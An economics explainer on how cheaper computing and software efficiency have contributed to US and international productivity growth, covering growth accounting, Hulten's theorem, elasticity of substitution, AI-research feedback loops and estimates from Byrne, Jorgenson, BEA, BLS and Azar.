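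Charles Leiserson of MIT uses matrix multiplication to show how much speed ordinary code can waste. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), he multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. His 18-core server could in theory do 836 billion of these a second. A later lecture by his colleague Tao Schardl (2023) has the full results.

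| Version of the program | Seconds | Speed relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the steps in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| Plus automatic optimization | 55 | 385 |
| Plus all 18 cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |
| Plus work divided into smaller blocks | 1.3 | 16,197 |
| Plus instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.7 | 30,272 |
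| Plus the same instructions chosen by hand | 0.4 | 53,292 |

Every version does the same arithmetic. Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out each statement, while a C program is translated into the machine's own instructions beforehand. Changing the order of the steps helps because fetching numbers from main memory is slow. A processor fetches them in blocks of neighbors and keeps them in a small, fast memory called a cache. The original order kept jumping 4,096 places ahead in one of the grids, so the processor used one number from each block and had to fetch another. The new order uses the neighbors too, and the program runs 6.5 times as fast.

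Mytton quotes a slightly larger total, 62,806-fold, from the 2020 *Science* article by Leiserson and his co-authors. Both numbers overstate the waste in practice. Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to divide among cores, and most people who multiply large matrices in Python use a library of code that specialists have already tuned.

Everyday programs, by contrast, waste speed because programmers save time by adapting existing code to new jobs, in layers. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives an example in which each layer is 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose. After twenty layers, the program runs at about 1% of the possible speed (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

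It often makes sense to leave inefficient software alone. Suppose the six-hour Python program runs on a rented server that costs $2 an hour, so each run costs $12. A programmer who charges $100 an hour and needs eight hours to speed it up costs $800. The work pays for itself only if the company runs the program at least 67 times. If the price of the server halves, the company needs 134 runs. Cheaper hardware therefore leads companies, reasonably, to accept slower software. Neil Thompson argues in the MIT account that companies like Google and Amazon are the exception, because their data centers are so large that a small improvement saves a great deal of money.

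Some of the extra work also brings benefits, such as better graphics, stronger security or programs that take less time to write. According to slides from the University of Washington, software's job is to use up hardware advances, but programmers use up a lot of them unnecessarily. It is unclear how much of the total is waste, but the trillion-fold falls that Nordhaus measured in the cost of a calculation overstate how much cheaper it became to write a letter or do the accounts.

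Now that chips improve more slowly, programmers can also speed up computing by removing this waste, and AI can help. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller pieces of Leiserson's grids, his method would remove about 80% of the multiplications but require more additions. *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better* describes how an AI system found record-setting methods of this kind in 2022 and people soon beat them.

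In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had made one matrix routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the routine was a small part of the job.

### One program, a billion users

If a program costs $100 million to write, the cost is $100 per user with a million users and 10 cents per user with a billion. A chip factory eventually reaches capacity, but a software company can add users without writing the program again, so its marginal cost stays close to zero.

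Algorithms spread even more cheaply because their inventors usually publish them. Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* (2021) describes an "algorithmic commons" that any programmer can use. One good algorithm can speed up thousands of programs whose developers paid nothing for it.

Other costs grow with the number of users. Suppose each user of the $100 million program costs the company $2 for customer support, protection against attacks, and electricity. The cost per user is then $102 with a million users and $2.10 with a billion. At a billion users, the $2 makes up 95% of the cost, so adding more users hardly lowers the average. Business software can benefit even less from scale, because each large customer may want its own version and a popular program attracts more attackers.

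Buyers don't automatically get the low price either. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of a copy, the company would never recover its $100 million. Copyright lets it charge more, so it can keep charging $30 for something that costs it $2.10 until a rival appears.

Network effects make rivals less likely. A product has network effects if each new user makes it more useful to the others. A messaging app with 10 users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 100 users can connect 4,950. The app's value surely grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because most people write to only a few others. Still, a newcomer with a better app has to persuade whole groups of friends to switch together. Software often has economies of scale as well, which lower its average cost. Together, these effects help a few firms dominate a market, and some economists think this dominance has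 slowed growth.

### Renting a share of a giant computer

Cloud computing applies economies of scale to computing hardware. Companies such as Amazon build huge data centers and rent out computing and storage over the internet. Customers save money partly because they need the machines at different times. Suppose a tax-software firm needs 100 servers in April and 20 in other months, and a toy seller needs 100 in December and 20 otherwise. They would need 200 servers if each bought its own, but only 120 if they shared.

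The saving is limited because customers' busy periods overlap. Mytton estimates that even the best giant data centers use only around half of their capacity, and that most systems use much less.

NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018) summarizes the main study of cloud prices, by the economists David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel. The study found that prices for basic cloud services fell at double-digit annual rates between 2014 and 2016. Revenue from web services grew by 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016, so customers bought far more as prices fell.

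That pace didn't last, at least for storage. According to FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud’s New Normal*, a trade newsletter, Amazon announced 107 price cuts between 2006 and 2021, but the starting price of its standard storage has been 2.3 cents per gigabyte since December 2016. If it had kept falling by 10% a year, it would now be about 0.8 cents. (Inflation has lowered the real price, by roughly a quarter.)

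This is the list price of one service, and large customers negotiate discounts. We also can't tell from it why Amazon stopped cutting the price. Amazon's own costs may have stopped falling, as the slowdown in hardware would suggest, or the company may be keeping the savings. Moving years of stored data to another provider is expensive, so Amazon has less reason to pass on any savings.

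## How does cheaper computing raise a country's output?

Cheaper computing raises output in two ways. Companies that use computers buy more of them, so their workers have more equipment for each hour of work. Companies that make computers, chips and software produce more with the same workers and factories. Economists estimate both effects with growth accounting, a method that splits output growth into the contributions of labor, each kind of capital and total factor productivity (TFP).

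### The growth-accounting equation

In words, growth in labor productivity is the sum of:

- for each type of capital, its income share (the fraction of total income paid to it) times the growth of that capital per hour worked
- labor's income share times the growth of labor quality, which rises when workers have more schooling or experience
- TFP growth

The version in symbols used by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, comes to this:

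%Δ(Y/H) = Σ αⱼ × %Δ(Kⱼ/H) + αᴸ × %Δq + %ΔTFP

Here %Δ means percentage growth per year, Y is output and H is hours worked. Kⱼ is the amount of capital of type j, which can be computer hardware, software, communications equipment or everything else. αⱼ is the share of income that goes to capital of type j, αᴸ is the share that goes to labor, and q is labor quality.

Income shares serve as the weights because of how companies decide what to buy. If a computer costs $1,000 a year to rent, a company keeps renting more until the next one would add less than $1,000 to its output. If every company does this, and computers earn 4% of the country's income, then 1% more computers adds about 0.04% to output. This reasoning assumes competitive markets. If a company's computers also help its suppliers, who pay nothing for the benefit, the income share understates what the computers add, and the difference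 is counted in total factor productivity (TFP).

Most companies own their computers, so economists have to estimate what it would cost to rent them. They multiply a machine's price by the sum of three yearly rates: the return its owner needs, the wear, and the fall in the price of an equally good machine. If a $1,000 server has a required return of 5%, wear of 15% and a price that falls 20% a year, its yearly rent is 40% of its price, or $400. An office building with the same required return that wears out at 3% a year and holds its price has a yearly rent of only 8% of its price.

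A dollar's worth of computers therefore has to earn five times as much as a dollar's worth of offices. If the country's computers are worth 10% of a year's output, they earn 4% of its income. Jorgenson notes that when American companies shifted toward IT, they shifted toward capital with a higher marginal product, which means that an extra dollar of it added more output. (Much of that output only replaces the value that the machines lose each year, so people's gain in consumption is smaller than the gain in GDP.)

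### Using computers and making them

Suppose IT capital earns 4% of a country's income and IT capital per hour worked grows 20% a year. This increase, called capital deepening, then adds 4% × 20% = 0.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth.

Suppose also that the industries that make IT account for 3% of output and their TFP grows 10% a year. That adds 3% × 10% = 0.3 points. Together, the two routes contribute 1.1 points a year, about half the 2¼% annual growth in US labor productivity since 1889, as estimated by Byrne and colleagues.

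IT's contribution to output growth depends as much on its weight as on the technology. If IT capital earned 2% of income instead of 4%, the same 20% growth in that capital would add only 0.4 percentage points. The weights for IT are small everywhere. In the United States, the industries that make IT produced less than 7% of business output throughout the period from 1974 to 2012.

The weight for the producing route is an industry's total sales divided by GDP. Sales to other companies count because gains in one industry carry over to the industries that buy from it, so the weights can add up to more than 100%. If computer makers spend 30% of their revenue on chips, a 10% gain in the efficiency of chip making lets them make about 3% more computers for the same money. A 10% gain in their own efficiency would add to that.

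Few industries report their efficiency directly, so Byrne and colleagues infer it from prices. If computer makers' wages and materials become 2% more expensive in a year and quality-adjusted computer prices still fall 15%, total factor productivity (TFP) in the industry must have grown by about 17%. The estimate of how much IT capital companies have bought uses the same price index, so an error in the index distorts both estimates.

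If a country imports all its computers, cheaper computing raises its output only through the use of those computers. The United States moved partway toward this position after 2000, as companies shifted the manufacture of chips and computers abroad.

Computers may also raise output in a way that is not counted as IT's contribution in the equation. A retailer that reorganizes its warehouses around computers may move more goods with the same staff and equipment. This gain shows up as TFP in retailing, and economists cannot tell it apart from gains that have nothing to do with computers.

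### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small efficiency gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain times the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. Suppose a country with an output of $1,000 billion spends $40 billion on computing. If computing becomes 10% more efficient, the country can get the same amount for about $4 billion less and spend the money on something else, so output rises by about 0.4%. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same rule for the effect of a 1% productivity gain in the AI sector.

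Economists can estimate how much a small drop in the price of computing raises output without knowing what people use the computing for. Companies have already arranged their business so that an extra dollar spent on computing does about as much good as an extra dollar spent on anything else. They will rearrange it a little when computing gets cheaper, but for a small price change the extra gain from doing so is negligible.

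Multiplying an input's share of output by the percentage change in its supply gives a poor estimate when the change is large. Electricity makes up roughly 2% of US output. By this rule, losing 1% of the supply would reduce output by about 0.02%, which is plausible. The rule also implies that losing all of it would reduce output by only about 2%, when in fact most production would stop. As electricity became scarce, people would pay far more for what was left, and its share of output would rise well above 2%.

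*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes. The effect on output then depends on details the theorem lets economists ignore, including how easily companies can replace one input with another and how industries buy from one another. These details matter a great deal for computing because its cost fell so much. Economists can still add up the effects of many small steps, but only if they update computing's weight at each step.

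### One price cut or many

Suppose the price of computing halves once and then stays there. If companies keep spending the same share of their income on computing, they eventually get twice as much of it. If computing has a weight of 4% in the country's output, this makes the country about 2.8% more productive. If companies take four years to buy the extra machines, productivity grows about 0.7 points a year faster during those years. Growth then returns to its old rate, but productivity stays at the higher level.

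For computing to add 0.8 percentage points to growth each year, the amount of computing has to grow 20% a year. A company with a constant computing budget can manage that if prices fall about 17% a year, because each dollar then buys 20% more than the year before. Once prices stop falling, the budget buys no more computing than it did the year before.

Computer prices keep falling only while computer makers keep becoming more productive. Bontadini and colleagues use economist Nicholas Oulton's result that, in the long run, the price of IT falls relative to other prices at a rate equal to the difference between total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the IT industries and TFP growth elsewhere. If TFP grows 17% a year in computer making and 1% in the rest of the economy, computers become about 16% cheaper a year relative to everything else.

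The growth-accounting equation lists capital deepening and TFP separately, but capital deepening depends partly on TFP. Companies buy more computers because better methods have made computers cheaper. In Byrne and colleagues' formula for steady long-run growth, capital deepening has no separate term because it depends on TFP, income shares and labor quality. Lasting growth therefore requires TFP to keep growing.

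Byrne and colleagues' projections illustrate the size of the knock-on effect. Labor productivity grows 1.80% a year in the baseline and 2.47% in a more optimistic scenario. The optimistic scenario assumes that chip prices fall 6 percentage points a year faster, that computer hardware prices fall nearly 4 points faster, and that TFP growth in the rest of the business sector rises from 0.34% to 0.62% a year because new technology spreads faster. The faster TFP growth outside IT directly explains less than half of the increase in labor productivity growth. The rest comes from the IT industries themselves and from the extra capital that companies buy as a result. However, Byrne and colleagues assume that cheaper IT would speed up the other industries at all, and much of the result depends on that assumption.

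### Does spending rise or fall as computing gets cheaper?

The weight of computing can grow or shrink as its price falls, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2, companies use about 2% more computing per worker when the price of computing falls 1% relative to wages.

If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 2, companies use about four times as much computing and their spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 1, they use twice as much and spend the same. If it is 0.5, they use about 40% more and spend nearly 30% less. Companies use more computing in all three cases, so the change in spending is a better test of whether the elasticity is high than the rise in use.

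The rebound effect is a rise in use after a gain in efficiency. Its extreme form, the Jevons paradox, is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so cheap that people found many more uses for it. The condition is the same as for spending. If chips need half as much electricity for each calculation, total electricity use rises only if people then do more than twice as many calculations.

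The table shows how much this affects output, assuming that computing starts at 4% of income, its supply grows by the factor in the left column, and all other inputs stay the same.

| Supply of computing | Gain in output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Grows 10-fold | 3.7% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Grows 100-fold | 4.1% | 20% | 85% |
| Becomes unlimited | 4.2% | No limit | No limit |

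The three answers are fairly close for a doubling, which is why Hulten's theorem works for modest changes, but they differ widely after a 100-fold increase. With an elasticity of 2, computing would then take 29% of income, so each further gain would add a lot to output. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would take 0.04%, and further gains would add very little.

Most evidence on the elasticity of substitution comes from studies of capital and labor as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a survey whose many estimates average 0.3, the value they use, and two recent papers that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. In their framework, the elasticity between individual tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labor, because measured substitution includes companies handing whole tasks over to machines.

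The more direct evidence for computing itself is its share of income. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share paid to computers in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though companies now use far more computing. They interpret this as the result of an elasticity below one.

Computing's share moved in the direction that an elasticity of 0.5 predicts, but by much less. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of a calculation on a processor fell nearly 100-fold between 2000 and 2022. With that elasticity, the share should have fallen about tenfold, to under 0.5%. Part of the reason must be that IT capital includes software, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast. Another likely reason is that companies kept finding new uses for computers, which pushed the share back up. If so, 0.5 may be about right for the jobs that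 computers already do, while the economy as a whole behaves as if the elasticity were closer to one.

### What unlimited computing would be worth

With an elasticity of 0.5, there is a simple formula for the most that any input can add. Let C be the supply of computing and R the supply of everything else. Output Y then follows

1/Y = a/C + b/R

where a and b are constants that reflect how much each input matters.

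1. Computing's income share, s, is the part of the right-hand side that belongs to computing. So a/C equals s × 1/Y, and b/R equals (1 − s) × 1/Y.
2. If the supply of computing becomes unlimited, a/C falls to zero.
3. Only b/R remains, so the new value of 1/Y is (1 − s) times the old one.
4. Output has therefore grown by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

Software has a 2% share, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, which is the 2% gain from Jones's Stanford talk. Jones and Tonetti show that for any elasticity σ below one, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is the share. By this formula, unlimited software would add 0.7% to output at an elasticity of 0.25 and 6% at 0.75.

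The formula matters more when the share is large. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do at a computer accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. If machines did all of this work in unlimited quantities, output would rise about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, and 238% at 0.75. At an elasticity of one or more, output would rise without limit. Modest differences in the elasticity, well within the range of published estimates, therefore lead to very different predictions of AI's effect on output.

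These figures hold the rest of the economy fixed, so they leave out what the people who used to write software would produce in other jobs. If all the resources that now go into software moved to the other 98% of the economy, output would rise by another 2%, for a total of about 4%.

When machines can do a large share of tasks, output rises much more if workers move to the tasks that remain. In an example from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), machines can cheaply do 90% of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The formula that holds everything else fixed gives a 10-fold rise in output. If all workers move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor, and output rises 100-fold.

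That is still a level effect, but a 100-fold rise would mean growth of about 58% a year if it took ten years, and nearly 10% a year if it took fifty. When a level effect is that big, distinguishing it from a growth effect has little practical use. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that the elasticity would have to be below about a third to block such gains, and suggests that this may be too low to be plausible. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3 is just below that threshold.

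### When better computers help make better computers

Engineers use computers to design chips, and programmers use software to write more software. Whether this feedback loop can sustain growth without more people depends on two numbers.

Let r be the number of times a technology doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. Let a be the number of times effective research effort doubles when the technology doubles in quality once, because researchers have better tools. Doubling research effort once then improves the technology enough to double effective research effort another r × a times.

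If r × a is 0.5, the first doubling produces half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. The loop therefore makes hiring researchers twice as effective, but the gains from each round shrink toward zero. If r × a is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, and the technology keeps improving at a steady rate with no new researchers. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates.

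The feedback loop in chip design has evidently stayed below the threshold of 1. Above it, progress would have sped up even with a constant number of researchers, but the industry needed 18 times as many to keep the same pace. Computers helped chip designers a great deal, but doubling the number of transistors in a computer does not double what a research department gets done.

Software that writes software could be different, because the programs might do the research themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which AI does all the work of AI research. A better algorithm then lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, which makes a equal to 1. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, meaning the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort that went into it.

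The hard part is measuring quality in the right sense. A program that needs half as much computing for the same answer lets a company run twice as many copies, but copies working side by side can't always replace work that has to happen in order. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, doubling the number of researchers shortens the project by much less than half. That makes *a* smaller than 1, and Epoch AI argues that such limits could delay a takeoff.

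Better technology also raises output, which pays for more research and more machines. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this feedback loop with the loops between fields of research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The result depends largely on how fast automation spreads to new tasks, because bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if it spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold, and the economy falls just short of it if machines keep improving at their past average pace.

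Self-reinforcing progress in one industry can accelerate without raising the country's output much. Bontadini and colleagues separate the industry that makes AI from the companies that use it. Within the AI industry, each improvement lowers the cost of the next. These improvements reach other companies only as falling prices, and those companies respond much more slowly because they have to reorganize their work before they can make full use of AI.

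If software improved itself until it was practically free but still did only the jobs it does today, a country would get a one-time gain in output of a few percent. To raise growth for decades, software would have to keep taking over jobs that people do now, so that each fall in its price affected a larger part of the economy.

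## How much growth did computing deliver?

By the best-known estimate, computing accounted for close to half of the growth in US output per hour between 1974 and 2012. Byrne and colleagues made this estimate by applying the growth-accounting equation to US businesses outside farming. They split the period at 1995, when productivity growth sped up, and at 2004, when it slowed again. The table gives percentage points of growth a year.

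| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Using IT: computer hardware | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Using IT: software | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Using IT: communications equipment | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Using IT, total | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT: chips | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Making IT: computer hardware | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
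| Making IT: software | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Making IT: communications equipment | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Making IT, total | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| IT, using and making together | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| IT as a share of growth | 49% | 49% | 41% |
| Other capital | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Labor quality | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| TFP outside the IT industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Small corrections, such as one for how hard companies were running their machines, make up the rest.

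IT's contribution to growth nearly doubled after 1995, then fell by more than half after 2004. Even after that fall, it was 0.64 percentage points a year, well over a third of a growth rate of just over 1.5%. In all three periods, using IT added slightly more to growth than making it.

IT's share of growth did not rise during the boom, because productivity growth also sped up in the rest of the economy. Labor productivity growth rose by 1.50 percentage points after 1995, of which IT accounts for 0.73 and total factor productivity outside the IT industries for 0.77. How much of the boom computers caused therefore depends heavily on whether they also caused the gains in other industries.

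Within the IT industries, the biggest change was in chipmaking, whose contribution quadrupled after 1995. The contribution from making computers almost disappeared after 2004, partly because manufacturing moved abroad. The share of US business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000.

Over the 38 years, output per hour rose by about 107%. Without IT's contribution, and with everything else the same, it would have risen by about 46%. If we take the accounting at face value, IT therefore left output per hour about 42% higher. That is much more than the Council of Economic Advisers' 14% figure for the effect on GDP, even allowing for the parts of GDP that Byrne and colleagues leave out, such as government.

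These figures depend on which price index is used. According to the official index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), microprocessor prices barely fell in 2012. But Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out, so list prices probably didn't reflect growing discounts. Byrne and colleagues used a Federal Reserve index based only on each chip's launch price. That index fell 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. With the BLS index, they would have found less progress in chipmaking after 2006, and so a smaller contribution from IT.

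### Jorgenson's longer record

Dale Jorgenson built his growth accounts up from individual industries. *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2018) covers 65 industries from 1947 to 2014 and attributes nearly 80% of US growth to more capital and labor, and 20% to TFP. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow had found roughly the opposite. Much of the difference is because Jorgenson counted a better-educated worker, or a faster computer, as more input.

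Computing appears in Jorgenson's accounts mainly as capital. Before 1973, IT contributed less to growth than research and development. Between 1995 and 2014, it made up nearly half of capital's contribution. The industries that produce IT accounted for only 2.5% of the economy over the whole period, but about a third of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP). From 1973 to 1995 they were the main source of TFP growth, while the industries that use IT least reduced it.

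Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2016), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar U.S. Economic Growth*, describe growth in capital and labor as "the replication of established technologies", which is a poor description of computers. A company that replaced its 1990 computers with 2000 models got better machines, not just more of the same ones, and statisticians count that improvement as a larger quantity of capital.

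Jorgenson's estimates and those of Byrne and colleagues agree fairly well for the years before 1995 and less well for the boom. Jorgenson attributes 68% of TFP growth to IT in 1973–1989, 88% in 1989–1995 and about 66% in 1995–2002. Byrne and colleagues' figures in the table above imply 64% for 1974–1995 and only 44% for 1995–2004. Some of the gap probably comes from the different end dates, since TFP kept growing strongly after 2000 in industries that don't make IT.

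The two are closer on capital. Jorgenson found that capital added nearly a percentage point more to growth after 1995 than before, and that more than half of the increase came from IT.

### Accounts that run into the 2020s

The newest detailed account is from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026), which compiles US GDP. It covers the whole economy, including government, from 1997 to 2024. Output grew 2.33% a year. Computers and communications equipment added 0.22 percentage points of that and software added 0.20, for a total of 0.42. Buildings, land and inventories added 0.35 points, and the growing amount of work by people with college degrees added 0.59.

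Companies that make computers and electronics produced only about 1.5% of the country's output but accounted for more than a quarter of its TFP growth (0.17 of 0.65 percentage points). Three other industries produce much of the remaining IT: software and other publishing, data processing, and computer systems design. Including them raises the contribution to about 0.32 points, or nearly half of all TFP growth.

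Using and making IT together contributed about 0.74 percentage points a year, just under a third of output growth. That share is lower than in Byrne and colleagues' estimate, partly because BEA breaks down growth in total output, which also rises when people work more hours. But the 0.74 points is close to what Byrne and colleagues found for the years before and after the boom.

The mix has changed recently. From 2021 to 2024, hardware added only 0.10 points a year, while software added 0.29. (BEA chose 2021 as the dividing line because AI became popular in 2022, but three years is a short period for growth accounting.)

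The BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives another official account, for private businesses outside farming. Its categories are a little wider than IT, since information equipment includes medical instruments and software includes films, books and music.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth, % a year | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Points from using information equipment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
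| Points from using software and artistic works | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Growth in computer capital, % a year | 28.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Growth in software capital, % a year | 13.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The growth of computer capital, in the fourth row, explains most of the second row. In the 1990s American businesses increased their computer capital by nearly 29% a year, enough to multiply it 12-fold in a decade. Since 2007 it has grown by about 6% a year. Companies still buy huge numbers of computers, but growth accounting depends on how fast the total grows, and a large total is harder to increase at the same rate.

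Software has held up much better, and in 2024 it contributed four times as much as equipment. That gap is from a single year and may not last. Cloud computing may explain part of the shift, because a company that rents computing no longer owns the machines.

BLS does not estimate how much the IT industries added to TFP, so its figures cover only the use of IT. ITIF (2020), the Washington think tank behind the Council's 14% figure, instead adds up the contributions of different sectors. It finds that the digital economy added 0.49 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth between 2013 and 2017, which was most of that period's weak growth.

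### What shrinking alone was worth

Pablo Azar, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked how much lower productivity would be if electronics were as powerful as they are today but as large as they were in the 1960s. A carmaker can put a half-pound navigation device into a 4,000-pound car, but not a 5,500-pound supercomputer. As electronics shrink, more combinations of parts become possible, and some of them are better.

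Azar (2021), in *Moore's Law and Economic Growth*, turned this into an estimate as follows.

1. He took the typical weight of each kind of product in 2019 from records of shipments into the United States.
2. He assumed that the weight of semiconductors had halved every 18 months since 1960, and worked out how much heavier computers and other electronics would have been in each earlier year.
3. He gave each industry a weight limit. For a machine, the limit is the heaviest shipment on record. For service industries he chose 30 pounds, about what a worker could carry all day in a backpack.
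4. He counted the combinations of inputs that fit under each industry's limit in each year.
5. He compared growth in that count with growth in the industry's TFP. A 1% rise in the number of combinations went with a rise in productivity of about 0.004%.
6. He applied this rate to every industry and added up the results for the whole economy.

The rate in step 5 is tiny, but the number of possible combinations grew by about 26% a year in the average industry. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.09% a year. For the whole economy, Azar estimates a contribution of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points a year between 1960 and 2019, or 11.74% to 18.63% of TFP growth. Only the higher estimate includes the gains that one industry passes on to others.

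The timing fits what we know about when companies adopted computers. New combinations in manufacturing peaked in the 1970s, because large machines can hold large computers. In services they peaked in the late 1990s, once computers were small enough for a desk or a bag. Azar (2022), in *Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown*, estimates that most of the gains came between 1985 and 2005, when miniaturization accounted for 14.22% of productivity growth, and that miniaturization has added almost nothing since.

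Azar's 12% and the accounting estimates of 40% or more measure different things. Azar counts only the effect of smaller size. He leaves out faster chips, larger memories, the electronics industry's own productivity gains, and the extra output that companies get simply from having more computers. His 12% is also a share of TFP growth, which is only one part of the growth in output per hour.

The gains Azar measures are mostly missing from the accounting estimates of IT's contribution. If a machine-tool maker designs a better product around a small chip, the gain counts as TFP in machine tools, which Byrne and colleagues place outside the IT industries. Adding Azar's 0.1 points to their average of about 0.9 therefore makes more sense than choosing between the two estimates.

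The 0.004 estimate has a standard error of about 0.002, though, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. For manufacturing after 1990, the estimated effect is negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results also depend on Azar's assumption of an 18-month halving. With a two-year halving, which is closer to the record for transistor counts, a chip in 1960 would have been about 900 times lighter than Azar assumes. Electronics would then have fitted into products earlier, so some of the gains would probably move to earlier decades.

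### Europe, Japan and developing economies

Europe almost certainly got less productivity growth from IT than the United States did. ITIF reports that labor productivity grew 1.37% a year in the European Union between 1996 and 2006, against 2.06% in the United States. If IT supplied about half of the American growth, as Byrne and colleagues estimate, it added about 1.0 percentage point a year there. If it had added as much in Europe, everything else would have added less than 0.4 points. This argument is indirect, because the European figure does not separate IT from other sources of growth.

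Motohashi (2009), in *IT Innovation and Economic Growth*, finds that the contribution of IT capital to Japan's economic growth rose throughout the period from 1975 to 2007. IT capital accounted for about a third of growth in the 2000s, but the economy was growing slowly by then, so this contribution was modest in percentage points. The IT industries supplied 0.25 of the 0.57 percentage points of annual TFP growth, or 44%, similar to their share in the United States during the boom.

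Motohashi also separated out the effect of better chips, which was 0.13 points a year. Only 0.04 of that came through the IT industries, and the other 0.09 came through industries such as carmaking, which put chips into their own products. That larger share supports Azar's idea that much of the benefit of better electronics reaches people through products that they don't think of as computers.

In a fast-growing developing economy, computing can account for a much smaller share of growth than in a rich country, even if companies are buying computers quickly. Suppose a hypothetical developing country imports all its IT equipment, and its IT capital earns 1.5% of national income and grows 20% a year. IT then adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. That is only 5% of growth if the economy is growing 6% a year because workers are leaving farms for factories and the country is building roads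 and power plants. In a rich country growing 1.5% a year, the same 0.3 points would be 20% of growth. A small share therefore doesn't mean that computers are less useful in the developing country.

### What the accounts cannot show

Growth accounting assumes that companies get from a computer exactly what they pay for it, so any extra gain counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in the industries that use computers.

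The table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If computers caused all of the TFP growth outside the IT industries, their contribution in 1995–2004 would rise from 1.50 to 2.40 points, nearly 80% of all growth. In the slower periods it would hardly change, rising from 0.77 to 0.90 before the boom and from 0.64 to 0.70 after it. Hidden gains could be larger if something else was holding productivity down at the same time.

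Growth accounting can also overstate computing's contribution. If a company buys servers that sit idle, economists still count their estimated yearly rent as a contribution to output. The waste then appears as lower TFP elsewhere in the accounts.

GDP leaves out much of what people gain from online search, maps and video because they pay nothing for most of these services. *Accounting for Innovation in Consumer Digital Services* (Byrne and Corrado, 2019) estimates that innovations in these services were worth nearly $2,000 a year to each connected user between 1987 and 2017. Counting them would add 0.6 percentage points a year to US GDP growth in the last ten of those years, about as much as IT's entire contribution in the 2004–2012 accounts. This estimate is less certain than the others because it is difficult to value something that has no price. *The Digital Economy and Productivity* (Byrne,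 2022) adds that statisticians do not treat online platforms as a separate industry, which makes their output hard to find in the data.

Software, the largest part of IT investment, is another weak point. When Byrne and colleagues wrote, BEA had no good price index for much of it, and its stand-in figures showed the price of custom software rising. If the quality-adjusted price was falling, companies were getting more software than the accounts record.

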